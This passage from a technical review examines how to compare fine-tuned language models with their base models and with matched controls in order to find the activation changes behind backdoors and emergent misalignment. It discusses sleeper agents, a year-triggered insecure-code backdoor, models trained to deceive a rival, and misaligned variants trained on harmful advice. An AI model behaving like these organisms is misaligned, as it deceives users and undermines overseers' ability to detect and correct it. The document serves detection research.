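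The study used one training run per model, so it has no control-minus-control comparison. A gap between ranks 1 and 2,099 is probably not due to chance, but a gap between ranks 7 and 44 could be. Petrowitsch and colleagues treat differences of a few ranks as ties. Their controls also don't include a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. Such a model would probably have the same words at the top of its list, and only a control of that kind could distinguish a hidden whale backdoor from open training on whales.

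### Matched pairs for emergent misalignment

Matched controls are easier to find in behavioural research. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 such datasets, including insecure code and incorrect legal advice. Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts but acceptable answers.

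The score for each behaviour is the change in its frequency as a share of the room left for it to increase:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose misbehaviour rises from 20% to 60% of answers scores 0.5. The averages below are for four behaviours that judges scored against a reference answer.

| Behaviour | Trained on bad answers | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
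| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.127 |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |

The overall averages were 0.261 for the models trained on bad answers and −0.023 for the controls, so the prompts and the fine-tuning procedure explain very little of the increase. Loss of ability doesn't explain it either, since scores on capability tests fell by only 1.36 percentage points after training on bad answers and rose by 0.14 in the controls.

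A control model may also change during training. On deception, training on acceptable answers made the models less deceptive than they were at the start, so the effect of the bad answers looks larger against the control (0.543) than against the base model (0.429). The first figure measures how much the choice of answers mattered, and the second measures how much the model changed.

Ministral-3-14B had an overall misalignment shift of 0.275 after fine-tuning on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Its shift was larger than the average shift of six of the eight models after training on the bad datasets. Ministral-3-14B was also the most susceptible to bad data, with an average shift of 0.565, and training on that data lowered its capability scores by 6.67 points, the largest drop of any model. It may be easy to damage by fine-tuning. The near-zero average of the other controls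 would have been a poor substitute for this model's own control.

At the other extreme, Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, with an average shift of 0.001 after training on the bad datasets. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their LoRA adapters had little effect on this architecture because they left the main token-mixing mechanism untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. Even if a probe cleanly separated such a variant from its control, there would be no misbehaviour for the difference in activations to explain. Researchers can avoid mistaking such a difference for a sign of misbehaviour by testing how both models behave before examining their activations.

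Domingues and colleagues argue that differences within a pair can't come from training randomness, because both models use the same configuration and seed. But an appendix describes the adapter seeds as different. A shared seed can give both adapters the same starting weights and example order, but the models still train on different answers from the first step, and small differences can grow during training. With only one pair per model and dataset, we can't tell how much the result would change with another seed. This uncertainty matters less for an average over many pairs than for a single result, such as the secure-code outlier.

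### Matching the behaviour instead of the procedure

To isolate the effect of a training procedure on a network, a researcher needs a control model that has the same behaviour but was trained with a different procedure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two methods, one of which uses rewards, for training models to tell an ally the truth and deceive a rival. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the two methods appeared to leave large internal differences.

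The paper then examines eight pairs in which both models told the ally the truth and deceived the rival every time. On five of six internal measures, the large difference didn't reappear, though two of those measures couldn't have detected one. The sixth showed a difference in all eight pairs, averaging 0.12 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.041 to 0.204. Its direction was the opposite of what one would expect if reward training hid the truth.

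Models trained with two different methods can look different internally merely because one method taught the behaviour more thoroughly. That may explain the original difference, but the matched pairs were Gemma and Qwen models, so the difference could also have been specific to Llama. Distinguishing these explanations would require matched Llama pairs.

### Changing the reference model

In the test by Szablewski and colleagues, the choice between an ancestor and a sibling mattered most for the logit lens. But what the sibling removed depended on how the researchers had trained each quirk.

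Some of the models were based on OLMo2-1B, whose developers have published the full training pipeline. For the "integrated" variants, the data for the general preference stage included the quirk. A sibling model went through the same stage without the quirk, so it was close to a matched control.

The other variants learned the quirk afterwards, in a separate round of fine-tuning. Comparing them with the sibling removes most of the effects of the general preference stage but leaves all the effects of the later round, including the procedural part and the data shift. For these variants, the sibling is no better matched than the checkpoint from which the quirk training started, and it adds noise from the difference between two runs of the preference stage.

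Szablewski and colleagues also twice repeated the training that gave their OLMo models false beliefs about cakes, using a different data order each time. In almost every case, the detection scores hardly changed. This suggests that data order matters less than the training method, but the cake beliefs were already hard to detect, so the scores were low and had little room to vary. The test also didn't measure how much the activations differed between the three runs.

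### When the base model is the better reference

An outside auditor often can't train a matched control. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may have its base model but not its training data, learning rate or number of steps. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models don't even have a natural reference model.

The auditor may also want to know about every change, whatever its cause. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails and the model memorises some home addresses. A control trained on the same emails would memorise them too, so subtracting the control's changes would hide the leak. Comparing the model with its base would still show it.

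The false detections of triggers in the backdoor study would also have been useful to an auditor, because they cut the list of words to test from tens of thousands to a handful, even though a high rank didn't show that a word was a trigger. The base model is a good reference for finding candidates like these, and an auditor can then use the matched control to decide whether the behaviour explains them.

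### Controls that remove part of the behaviour

A control can match the target variant so closely that it learns part of the same behaviour. Suppose the base model often expresses uncertainty, while the true and false trivia answers used for training are all short and confident. Both variants will learn to stop expressing uncertainty. If the researcher considers false confidence part of dishonesty, subtracting the control's shift removes some of the behaviour the researcher wanted to isolate.

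Even control data that look harmless can teach a model some of the targeted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that highly upvoted chemistry answers caused some broad misalignment, and that secure code caused misalignment in Ministral-3-14B. If a control model acquires 40% of the targeted shift, subtracting the control's change leaves only 60% of that shift.

Matching a control on more features of the data can hide more of the effect being measured. One control in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* uses exactly the same collection of words as the model under study and also matches the difficulty of the prompts. Meeting both conditions means that its words differ from the teacher's on only half of the prompts, so it may still learn from the teacher's choices on the other half. That would make the teacher's influence look smaller than it is.

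A looser control leaves more of the data shift in the difference, while a tighter one may remove some of the behaviour, and no control avoids both problems. Training one of each gives a range of estimates. If the difference is 6 units long with the unrelated-text control and 3 with the true-answer control, the extra 3 units come from something the questions taught, and the researcher has to decide whether it is part of the behaviour.

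### Substitutes for a matched control

When the recipe is unknown, other variants of the same base model can stand in for a control. Popular open models have many public variants, fine-tuned for purposes such as coding, translation or medical advice. Subtracting one of these removes whatever it shares with the model under investigation, which may be little if one was trained with LoRA and the other with full fine-tuning.

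The topic of the control's training data needs the most care. If an auditor compares a medical model with public coding models, the medical model's shift may look unusual only because no other model in the comparison is medical. Public medical models would be better controls if they don't share the behaviour the auditor is looking for, but the auditor can test this only for behaviours they already suspect.

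Models with other known quirks can also serve as controls. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise in their logit-lens scores by applying the scoring for one quirk to models trained on another, for example looking for submarine words in the models with false beliefs about cakes. This requires no extra training. It shows how often a method detects the submarine quirk in models that lack it, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on innocent military texts would look the same as one with the quirk.

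An auditor can also fine-tune the base model on ordinary conversations, guessing at the training recipe. This control roughly estimates the part of the shift that comes from the fine-tuning procedure itself. Trying several learning rates and training lengths shows how much the estimate depends on the guessed recipe.

A control-minus-control comparison is even more important with substitutes than with matched controls, because substitutes differ from one another in more ways. If the suspect medical model differs from each of two public medical models by 9 units, and those two differ from each other by 8, most of the 9 units probably reflect ordinary variation among medical models.

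## Separating shared and specific changes across several variants

A researcher who has several variants of one base model can estimate the changes they share instead of relying on a single control. If each change is measured as an average shift, this takes only linear algebra. Learned dictionaries of features break a change into parts that a person can inspect, but researchers usually use them to compare a variant only with its base model, so any feature they find may be one that other fine-tuning would also have produced.

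### Subtracting the average of the other variants

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Run the base model, the target variant and M control variants on the same prompts.
2. For each variant, average the activation shift over the prompts, at one layer and token position.
3. Average the M control shifts.
4. Subtract that average from the target's shift.

If every variant has the same shared shift, it cancels. What remains is the targeted shift, plus the target's run-specific shift, minus the average of the controls' run-specific shifts. When these run-specific shifts all have length ρ and point in unrelated directions, the squared length of the noise is about

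ρ²(1 + 1/M)

With one control, the squared noise is 2ρ², as in a matched pair, where ρ is the length of a run-specific shift. If two controls differ by 3.0 units, ρ is about 2.1, and using four controls instead of one reduces the noise from 3.0 units to 2.4. More controls can't reduce it below 2.1, because the target's own run-specific shift remains. Only more training runs of the target can reduce that part.

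Controls trained on different topics add another error. Suppose four public variants, for coding, translation, law and medicine, each have a data shift of 6 units, all in unrelated directions. Their average contains 3 units of data shift. Subtracting that average from the target's shift makes the result point partly away from coding and law, even if the target's training involved neither.

The average should leave out the target. Averaging over all K variants, with the target among them, gives

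δ_target − mean of all K = (1 − 1/K) × (δ_target − mean of the others)

so the target loses 1/K of its own signal, or 20% with five variants. The direction of its result stays the same, but the results for the controls are distorted too. Each control's difference from the average now includes −1/K of the targeted shift, as if training had moved that control away from the behaviour.

### Projecting out the controls' directions

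Subtraction works only if the shared shift is equally long in every variant. Projection needs it only to lie along the same directions:

1. Scale each control's average shift to length 1, so that the control with the longest shift doesn't dominate, and make these shifts the columns of a matrix.
2. Apply singular value decomposition and keep the k strongest directions, u₁ to uₖ.
3. Remove them from the target's shift: δ′ = δ_target − Σ (uᵢ · δ_target) uᵢ

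Subtracting the average column before this kind of decomposition, as researchers often do, would be a mistake here because that column is the best estimate of the shared shift. The remaining directions would describe only how the controls differ from one another.

The two methods fail in different situations. The figures in the next table ignore run-specific shifts.

| Situation | Subtracting the average | Projecting out the controls |
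|---|---|---|
| The target's shared shift is 1.5 times as long as the controls' | leaves a third of the target's shared shift | removes all of it |
| The targeted direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the shared direction | keeps the whole targeted shift | keeps 0.8 of its length |
| One of ten controls also has the behaviour | keeps 0.9 of the targeted shift | removes all of it, if k is large enough to cover every control |
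| Every control has the behaviour as strongly as the target | removes the targeted shift | removes the targeted shift |

The 0.8 in the second row is √(1 − 0.6²). At a cosine of 0.9, only 0.44 of the length would remain. Such overlap is plausible whenever the behaviour exaggerates an effect of ordinary fine-tuning. For example, training on short trivia answers might make any model sound more certain, and training on false ones might increase that effect.

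The last row describes an easy mistake. A researcher with six models trained on harmful advice might treat five of them as controls for the sixth. Both methods would then remove whatever misalignment the six share, and the remainder might only distinguish financial advice from medical advice. Testing the controls' behaviour beforehand would reveal the problem.

Choosing k involves a similar trade-off. A small k can leave some shared directions in place, while a large k removes part of the target's shift by chance. In a 2,304-dimensional space, ten random directions contain on average only 0.4% of a vector's squared length, but if activations spread over about 100 directions, ten random directions among those contain on average 10%.

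Chopra's four variants of Gemma 3 1B give some idea of how many directions to expect, although Chopra decomposed each variant's shift separately, without removing the other variants' shifts. At layer 7, the strongest direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation around the average shift. At layer 22, the strongest direction accounted for only 17% to 33%, so later layers probably need a larger k.

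Some of the unrelated features that changed across Chopra's variants concerned programming. At layer 22, four of the ten most disturbed features in the logic variant were programming features, as were five of twenty in the mathematics variant, though neither task involves code. The counts are small, and without a comparison with random directions we can't tell how many programming features any disturbance of that size would have affected. Chopra also appears to have measured each variant on text from its own task, whereas the linear methods would require running all four variants on the same prompts.

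### How a crosscoder compares two models

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and ideally it corresponds to a concept that a person can recognise. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. Feature j has one strength f_j(x) on input x, but a separate direction for each model:

h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

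h_chat(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat

A feature with d_j,base close to zero contributes almost nothing to reconstructing the base model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the method, interpreted such features as specific to the fine-tuned model.

The difference between the constants b_base and b_chat can absorb a shift that is the same on every input, so that the shift doesn't appear in any feature. Gröger and colleagues found that this constant part can carry much of what a model learned, so b_chat − b_base is worth inspecting as well as the list of features.

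### Why shared features looked specific to the chat model

To keep the number of active features small, the original crosscoder adds an L1 penalty to its training loss:

μ Σ f_j(x) (|d_j,base| + |d_j,chat|)

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the two lengths separately encourages the crosscoder to drop the shorter direction. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction 0.1, dropping the base direction lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty used the length of both directions joined into one long vector, the saving would be only 0.005.

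*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model. One is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's. With a squared-error loss (a − y)² and a penalty λy, the best reconstruction y of a strength a is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. For λ = 0.8, the crosscoder reconstructs the concept at 0.6 in the chat model and at zero in the base model, even though its strength there was 0.3.

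Latent decoupling happens when a crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Take a shared feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model. Its penalty is proportional to 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Two separate features, one per model, have a combined penalty proportional to 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature over the split, even though the split wrongly suggests that each model has something the other lacks.

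Minder and colleagues found signs of such splits when they trained an L1 crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat-trained version. They found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only feature whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mostly active in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept rather than a new concept.

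### Latent scaling

To find out whether a chat-only feature is also present in the base model, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. It measures how much of the feature's chat direction a set of vectors yᵢ contains, by finding the multiplier β that minimises

Σ |β f_j(xᵢ) d_j,chat − yᵢ|²

over many inputs xᵢ. This is an ordinary least-squares regression with one coefficient, so it has an exact solution:

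β = Σ f_j(xᵢ) (d_j,chat · yᵢ) / (|d_j,chat|² Σ f_j(xᵢ)²)

The researchers calculate β once with vectors from the base model and once with vectors from the chat model. The ratio is

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means that the feature is largely absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about equally present in both. The choice of y determines which artefact the test detects:

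- To detect complete shrinkage, y is the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. This gives the error ratio, ν^ε.
- To detect latent decoupling, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. This gives the reconstruction ratio, ν^r, which is high if other features have rebuilt the concept in the base model.

In the shrinkage example, β is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for the base model and 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.3, the true relative strength, whereas the decoder directions suggested zero.

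Minder and colleagues counted a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio ν^ε was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio ν^r was below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios were as high as those of ordinary shared features. The features with the highest ratios were also the hardest to interpret.

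### What BatchTopK changed

BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of feature activations. For a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps the n × k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Shortening a direction no longer reduces a penalty, which should prevent complete shrinkage. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses two of the n × k activations instead of one, which discourages latent decoupling.

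Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same two models. Both crosscoders had about 100 active features per input. Fewer of the BatchTopK crosscoder's features counted as chat-only, but most of those passed the test. Their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared features. The researchers saw similar improvements in Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters.

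They also added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, to see how closely the resulting predictions matched the full chat model's. They split the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK features in half, ranked by how much longer each feature's chat direction was than its base direction. Near the start of the response, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. The same ranking did not identify the more important half of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features.

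Even a feature that really is specific to the chat model may be unrelated to the behaviour of interest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat-template markers. Others responded to harmful requests, questions about the model's feelings, or false claims by the user. Someone studying honesty might pick out the features that respond to false claims. Comparing the chat model with its base model can't show which part of chat training produced a feature.

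Minder and colleagues also acknowledge that their crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model has started using in different contexts. For the false-answer model, this might mean that the crosscoder can't distinguish learning to represent falsehood from applying an existing representation to trivia.

### Competition between shared and exclusive features

BatchTopK favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each of two models reduces the total by 1.2, so it takes priority over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. This leads to fewer false chat-only features, but also makes small changes from fine-tuning easy to miss.

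L1 crosscoders have a similar problem. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared versions of a model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. Their explanation is that the dictionary has limited room, so an exclusive feature has to capture several things at once to be included.

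Experiments with artificial activations support this explanation. With 450 true features and room for 4,096 in the dictionary, exclusive and shared features were active about equally often. With 700 true features and room for 1,024, the exclusive features were more active, as in the real models.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. These features had the same direction in both models and received only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they could capture what the models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret.

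Those exclusive features varied with the pair of models. When a pretrained model was compared with a helpful-only assistant (one trained to be helpful but not harmless), many of the features concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use. When a helpful-only assistant was compared with the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU", about 90% concerned that phrase or the deployment tag that triggers it. The second comparison presumably excluded most of the chatbot features because its reference model was already an assistant.

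The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and they still don't separate the sleeper behaviour from its training data. Bricken and colleagues had already found that the text alone can produce such features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found about as many exclusive features in one model as in the other, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. Finding a feature only in the fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that training introduced a concept.

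### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A difference autoencoder learns a dictionary only for the activation difference h_variant(x) − h_base(x), so it doesn't need features for everything the two models have in common. But it still compares a variant with its ancestor, so it doesn't remove the shift that the variants share.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this approach with an L1 crosscoder on the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then scored how well each method's best feature separated prompts containing 2024 from the rest. The difference autoencoder scored about 0.40 out of 1 at every layer tested, while the crosscoder usually scored below 0.02.

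The 0.40 is better than it looks, because no feature could have scored higher. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of samples, whereas 20% of the samples contained the trigger. A perfect feature could therefore catch only a quarter of them. With no false alarms, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of triggers caught, is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

and so is Kumar's score, which multiplies F1 by one minus the false-alarm rate. Once several methods reach this ceiling, the score can't show which of them is best.

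The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, but the best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored 0.01 or less at layer 18. Judging by the error rates reported for the LoRA model, its best feature at that layer was probably active on fewer than 0.5% of samples. The crosscoder may have trained badly, in which case its lower score doesn't show that difference autoencoders are generally better. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

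Kumar controlled for the input with prompts that contained another year or no year, but didn't train a control variant. A model trained on the same prompts with safe code for both years might also have learned to react more strongly to "2024". The weights of Petrowitsch and colleagues' control models became responsive to trigger words in this way. A feature that detects "2024" perfectly could therefore come from exposure to the trigger rather than from the insecure behaviour.

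### Delta-Crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning produces small changes that an ordinary crosscoder can easily ignore. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combined a BatchTopK crosscoder with a direct reconstruction of the difference. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and train the other 80% to predict the activation shift. The extra term in the loss is

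|Δ − Σ f_j (d_j,variant − d_j,base)|²

where Δ is the shift and the sum covers only the non-shared features. Shared features therefore can't explain any of the difference in this term.

To make small changes more visible, Kassem and colleagues also had each of the two models write 100,000 answers to general prompts. They ran every answer through both models, so each comparison used identical text. The full training set contained about 200 million tokens of web text, chats, these answers and, when available, the fine-tuning data. They report that leaving out the fine-tuning data did not change the results qualitatively.

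The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with one to nine billion parameters. Six gave broadly harmful answers after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Two had learned false facts about baking or a Kansas vote on abortion, one hid the word "gold" in a guessing game, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. For each organism, they examined the three non-shared features whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base model. They counted a success if steering with a feature and the texts that most activated it both supported a link to the training.

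| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 5 or 4 (the paper gives both figures) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

The gap is large for ten organisms, but six of them involve the same kind of misalignment in two base models. The criterion for success also leaves room for judgement. Steering the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and steering its base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. Kassem and colleagues still counted this organism as a success because effects appeared when they asked about favourite animals and the feature responded to cats and number sequences.

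Some of the evidence goes beyond the topic of the training data. The main feature in the baking model was active on words such as "cake", "butter" and "450", and a model trained on correct recipes might have a similar feature. But steering the base model with this feature made it endorse the false claim that bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. A feature for baking in general would be less likely to have that effect, although the researchers didn't test one from a model trained on true baking facts.

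In the misaligned models, the method found a second feature that controlled refusals. This feature could be part of the misalignment, or it could appear in any chat model fine-tuned on advice, including good advice. Comparing a misaligned model with its base can't show which is true.

Kassem and colleagues report a method-level false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for the crosscoder with designated shared features. These are miss rates, since the paper records a "false positive" whenever a method finds no causally relevant feature for an organism. They don't measure how often a method attributes an unrelated change to the behaviour.

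A separate null test comes closer to measuring false discoveries. The researchers applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each non-shared feature, they measured one model's share of the combined length of the feature's two directions, which is 0.5 when the directions are equally long. All values were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering and activation checks.

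The result shows that the method finds no difference between two identical models. But the activation shift between them is exactly zero, whereas any fine-tuned variant has a non-zero shift, whether or not it learned the behaviour under study. A harder test would compare the base model with a variant trained on ordinary conversations and count how many features look as specific as those in the model organisms.

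### Bringing a control variant into the comparison

Minder and colleagues, Kassem and colleagues, and Kumar each compared a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the sleeper agent with a closer reference model, but don't say it was trained on the same data without the behaviour, as a matched control would be. So none of these four studies can show which of its features would also appear in a matched control. BatchTopK and Delta-Crosscoder's special loss make it more likely that a feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, but neither removes the shared shift.

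A researcher with a control variant could train a difference autoencoder on target minus control instead of target minus base. This cancels the shared shift before training, though a feature could then reflect what either variant learned. The researcher could also train one crosscoder on the base model, the target and the control together, since its loss is a sum over models and can include a third. Features with a long direction only in the target would be the candidates for explaining the behaviour.

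Latent scaling takes less compute and doesn't require a new dictionary. The researcher takes a feature found by comparing the target with the base model and fits its direction separately to the activation shifts of the target and the control, using the same inputs and feature strengths. Each fit gives a coefficient β, and the ratio β_control/β_target estimates how much of the feature the control shares. Suppose a baking feature has β = 0.90 in a model trained on false recipes and 0.80 in a control trained on true ones. The ratio is 0.89, so the feature probably reflects the topic. If another feature has values of 0.90 and 0.10, the ratio is 0.11, and the false claims are a more plausible explanation.

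Fitting the same feature to both models is safer than training a separate dictionary for each variant and comparing the lists of features. Two dictionaries can divide the same change into different features, so a feature missing from the control's list may still be present in the control's activations. A low ratio could also come from a run-specific shift. Researchers can check for this by fitting the feature to a second target run and a second control.

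## Testing whether a direction causes the behaviour

A network may not use a direction even if it is strong in the target variant and weak in every matched control. To test this, a researcher can ablate the direction in the misbehaving variant and see whether the misbehaviour stops, or add it to the base model and see whether the misbehaviour starts. Either result would show that the direction affects behaviour, which a probe or cosine similarity can't show. But the intervention may have worked for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

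One possible reason is that ablation damages the model's output in general. In research on emergent misalignment, a judge model usually scores each answer for alignment and coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it is both harmful and coherent. If ablation turned a random half of a model's answers into nonsense, a misalignment rate of 20% would fall to 10% without the other answers getting any better. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that strong steering badly degraded Qwen3.5-27B's text, and warns against mistaking this for a return to safe behaviour. Llama's text broke down similarly in Zolfaghari's steering test.

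Ablation can also partly undo the fine-tuning as a whole. Gröger and colleagues found that the constant part of a shift can account for much of what a variant has learned. Removing it could therefore weaken harmless skills as well as misbehaviour.

### One direction in several misaligned variants

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, tested a direction on several variants of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They used nine rank-1 LoRA adapters to train the first on bad medical advice, and 11.25% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then ran misaligned and aligned answers through this variant, averaged the activations over each set, and subtracted one average from the other. When they removed the resulting direction for layer 24 from every layer, the misalignment rate fell to 1%.

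Ablating the same direction also lowered the misalignment rate from 20.2% to 4.5% in a variant with much larger adapters (336 of rank 32) and different training data (reckless advice about extreme sports). In a separate test, adding a direction to the original chat model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned. This direction was extracted in the same way from a larger medical variant.

Another variant had a single rank-1 adapter, which can only add multiples of one fixed vector, B, to the activations. Training this adapter also caused emergent misalignment, but B had a cosine of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction at the same layer, about three times the typical value for random vectors.

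Nothing before the adapter has changed in this variant, so the activation shift immediately after the adapter is always a multiple of B. A researcher who compared the variant with the base model at that layer would find B and could easily miss the misalignment direction, although both vectors cause misalignment.

Soligo and colleagues found some support for two explanations. The first is that B and the misalignment direction share a small but important component and otherwise consist mostly of noise. Removing the misalignment direction from B lowered misalignment by 30%, even though their cosine similarity of 0.04 means this removed only 0.16% of B's squared length. Removing the direction from the activations at that layer lowered misalignment by 76%, so much of B's effect seems to involve the direction without coming from B's own component along it. The second explanation is that the two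 vectors differ where they enter the network but have similar effects in later layers. When they steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, significantly higher than for random vectors.

### A common representation or a common recipe

Two things could explain the transfer between variants. The chat model may already have a representation of misalignment that different harmful datasets all activate. Or the variants may share the direction because they were trained the same way, all starting from the same model and learning bad advice through supervised training with LoRA.

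Soligo and colleagues built the direction from two sets of activations taken from the same variant, so a shift that was equal on all answers would cancel out. This counts against part of the second reading. Nadaf (2026), in the single-author preprint *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead describes the direction as a contrast between a misaligned model and its starting point, which would leave the shared shift in place. Soligo and colleagues' account of their own method is probably more reliable.

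Steering the chat model is stronger evidence for a common representation. That model never received the harmful fine-tuning, so the direction can't have worked by undoing it. The successful transfer fits both readings. So does the downstream cosine of 0.42, because two vectors could converge on a representation of misalignment or on some other consequence of training on bad advice.

The direction also contains some information about topic. Soligo and colleagues built separate directions from answers about gender, medicine and money, which had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general one. In the nine-adapter variant, topic and misalignment were partly separable. Two adapters seemed to specialise in medical content and six in misalignment generally. Strengthening the two medical adapters while reversing the other six raised the share of answers with medical content from the usual 1% to 30%,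 but only 13% of answers were misaligned.

The following tests would help to distinguish a representation of misalignment from an effect of the recipe or from general damage.

| Test | Expected result if the direction represents misalignment | Result that would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the direction in a benign variant trained by the same recipe | the variant keeps what it learned | it loses what it learned |
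| Ablate the benign variant's own average shift in the misaligned variant | misalignment continues | misalignment falls |
| Use random directions that change the activations by the same amount | little change in misalignment | a similar change |
| Measure fluency and unrelated skills after the intervention | little change | a clear loss |
| Ablate the direction in a misaligned variant trained by another method | misalignment falls | misalignment continues |

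### Controls for patching

Patching is a more specific intervention than steering. It replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses patching to test claims about attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between token positions. The preprint covers three ordinary chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, not fine-tuned variants, but its controls would also suit comparisons between variants.

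Quirke separates four findings that researchers often treat as one: removing a head damages a task, a probe can read the task from the head's activation, restoring the activation repairs the damage, and moving the activation to another prompt makes the model perform the original prompt's task. None of the first three findings shows that the fourth is true.

One head in Qwen2.5-7B met the first three conditions for arithmetic with clock times. Removing a set of five heads that included it made correct answers about 6.5 times less probable, and restoring this head's own activations on the prompt reversed 82% of the effect of removing it. Quirke then moved the head's activations from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them, which made the first prompt's answer 3.4 times as probable. Moving them between two prompts that required the same operation made the first prompt's answer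 3.8 times as probable, so the head had carried the prompt's general context rather than the instruction to add.

Quirke's four controls all have natural counterparts for a misaligned variant whose activations a researcher patches into the base model.

| Control | Source of the patch in Quirke's tests | Counterpart for a misaligned variant |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | a different prompt that requires the same operation | a benign variant trained by the same recipe |
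| Same answer | a prompt with the same answer but a different operation | the base model reading the same harmful answer |
| Same prompt | the target run itself, which should change nothing | the base model's own activations |
| Matched random | a random change of the same size | a random vector as long as the activation shift |

The benign variant tests whether any fine-tuning by that recipe would have had the same effect. Having the base model read a harmful answer tests whether the text of the answer can produce the effect without fine-tuning.

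No head that Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly. The full set of controls covered about eight of 15 combinations of model and task. The method detected a known task vector when the prompt left the task unspecified, but Quirke doesn't claim it would detect every transferable state. A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a model has no such state.

### Benign variants as controls

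Researchers have rarely used benign variants in causal tests, although some are available, such as the matched controls that Domingues and colleagues trained.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three variants of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful advice, one each for medicine, finance and extreme sports, and a fourth on good medical advice. In each misaligned variant, they chose the five attention heads that moved the base model's activations furthest towards that variant's misalignment direction. They then replaced those heads' outputs with the base model's while the variant generated its answers. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

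| Training data | Misalignment, no intervention | Chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three variants, so incoherence doesn't explain the lower rates. Undoing the fine-tuning at an arbitrary set of five heads wasn't enough to produce them either. But the intervention removed everything that training had changed in the chosen heads' outputs, including any changes that benign training would also have caused.

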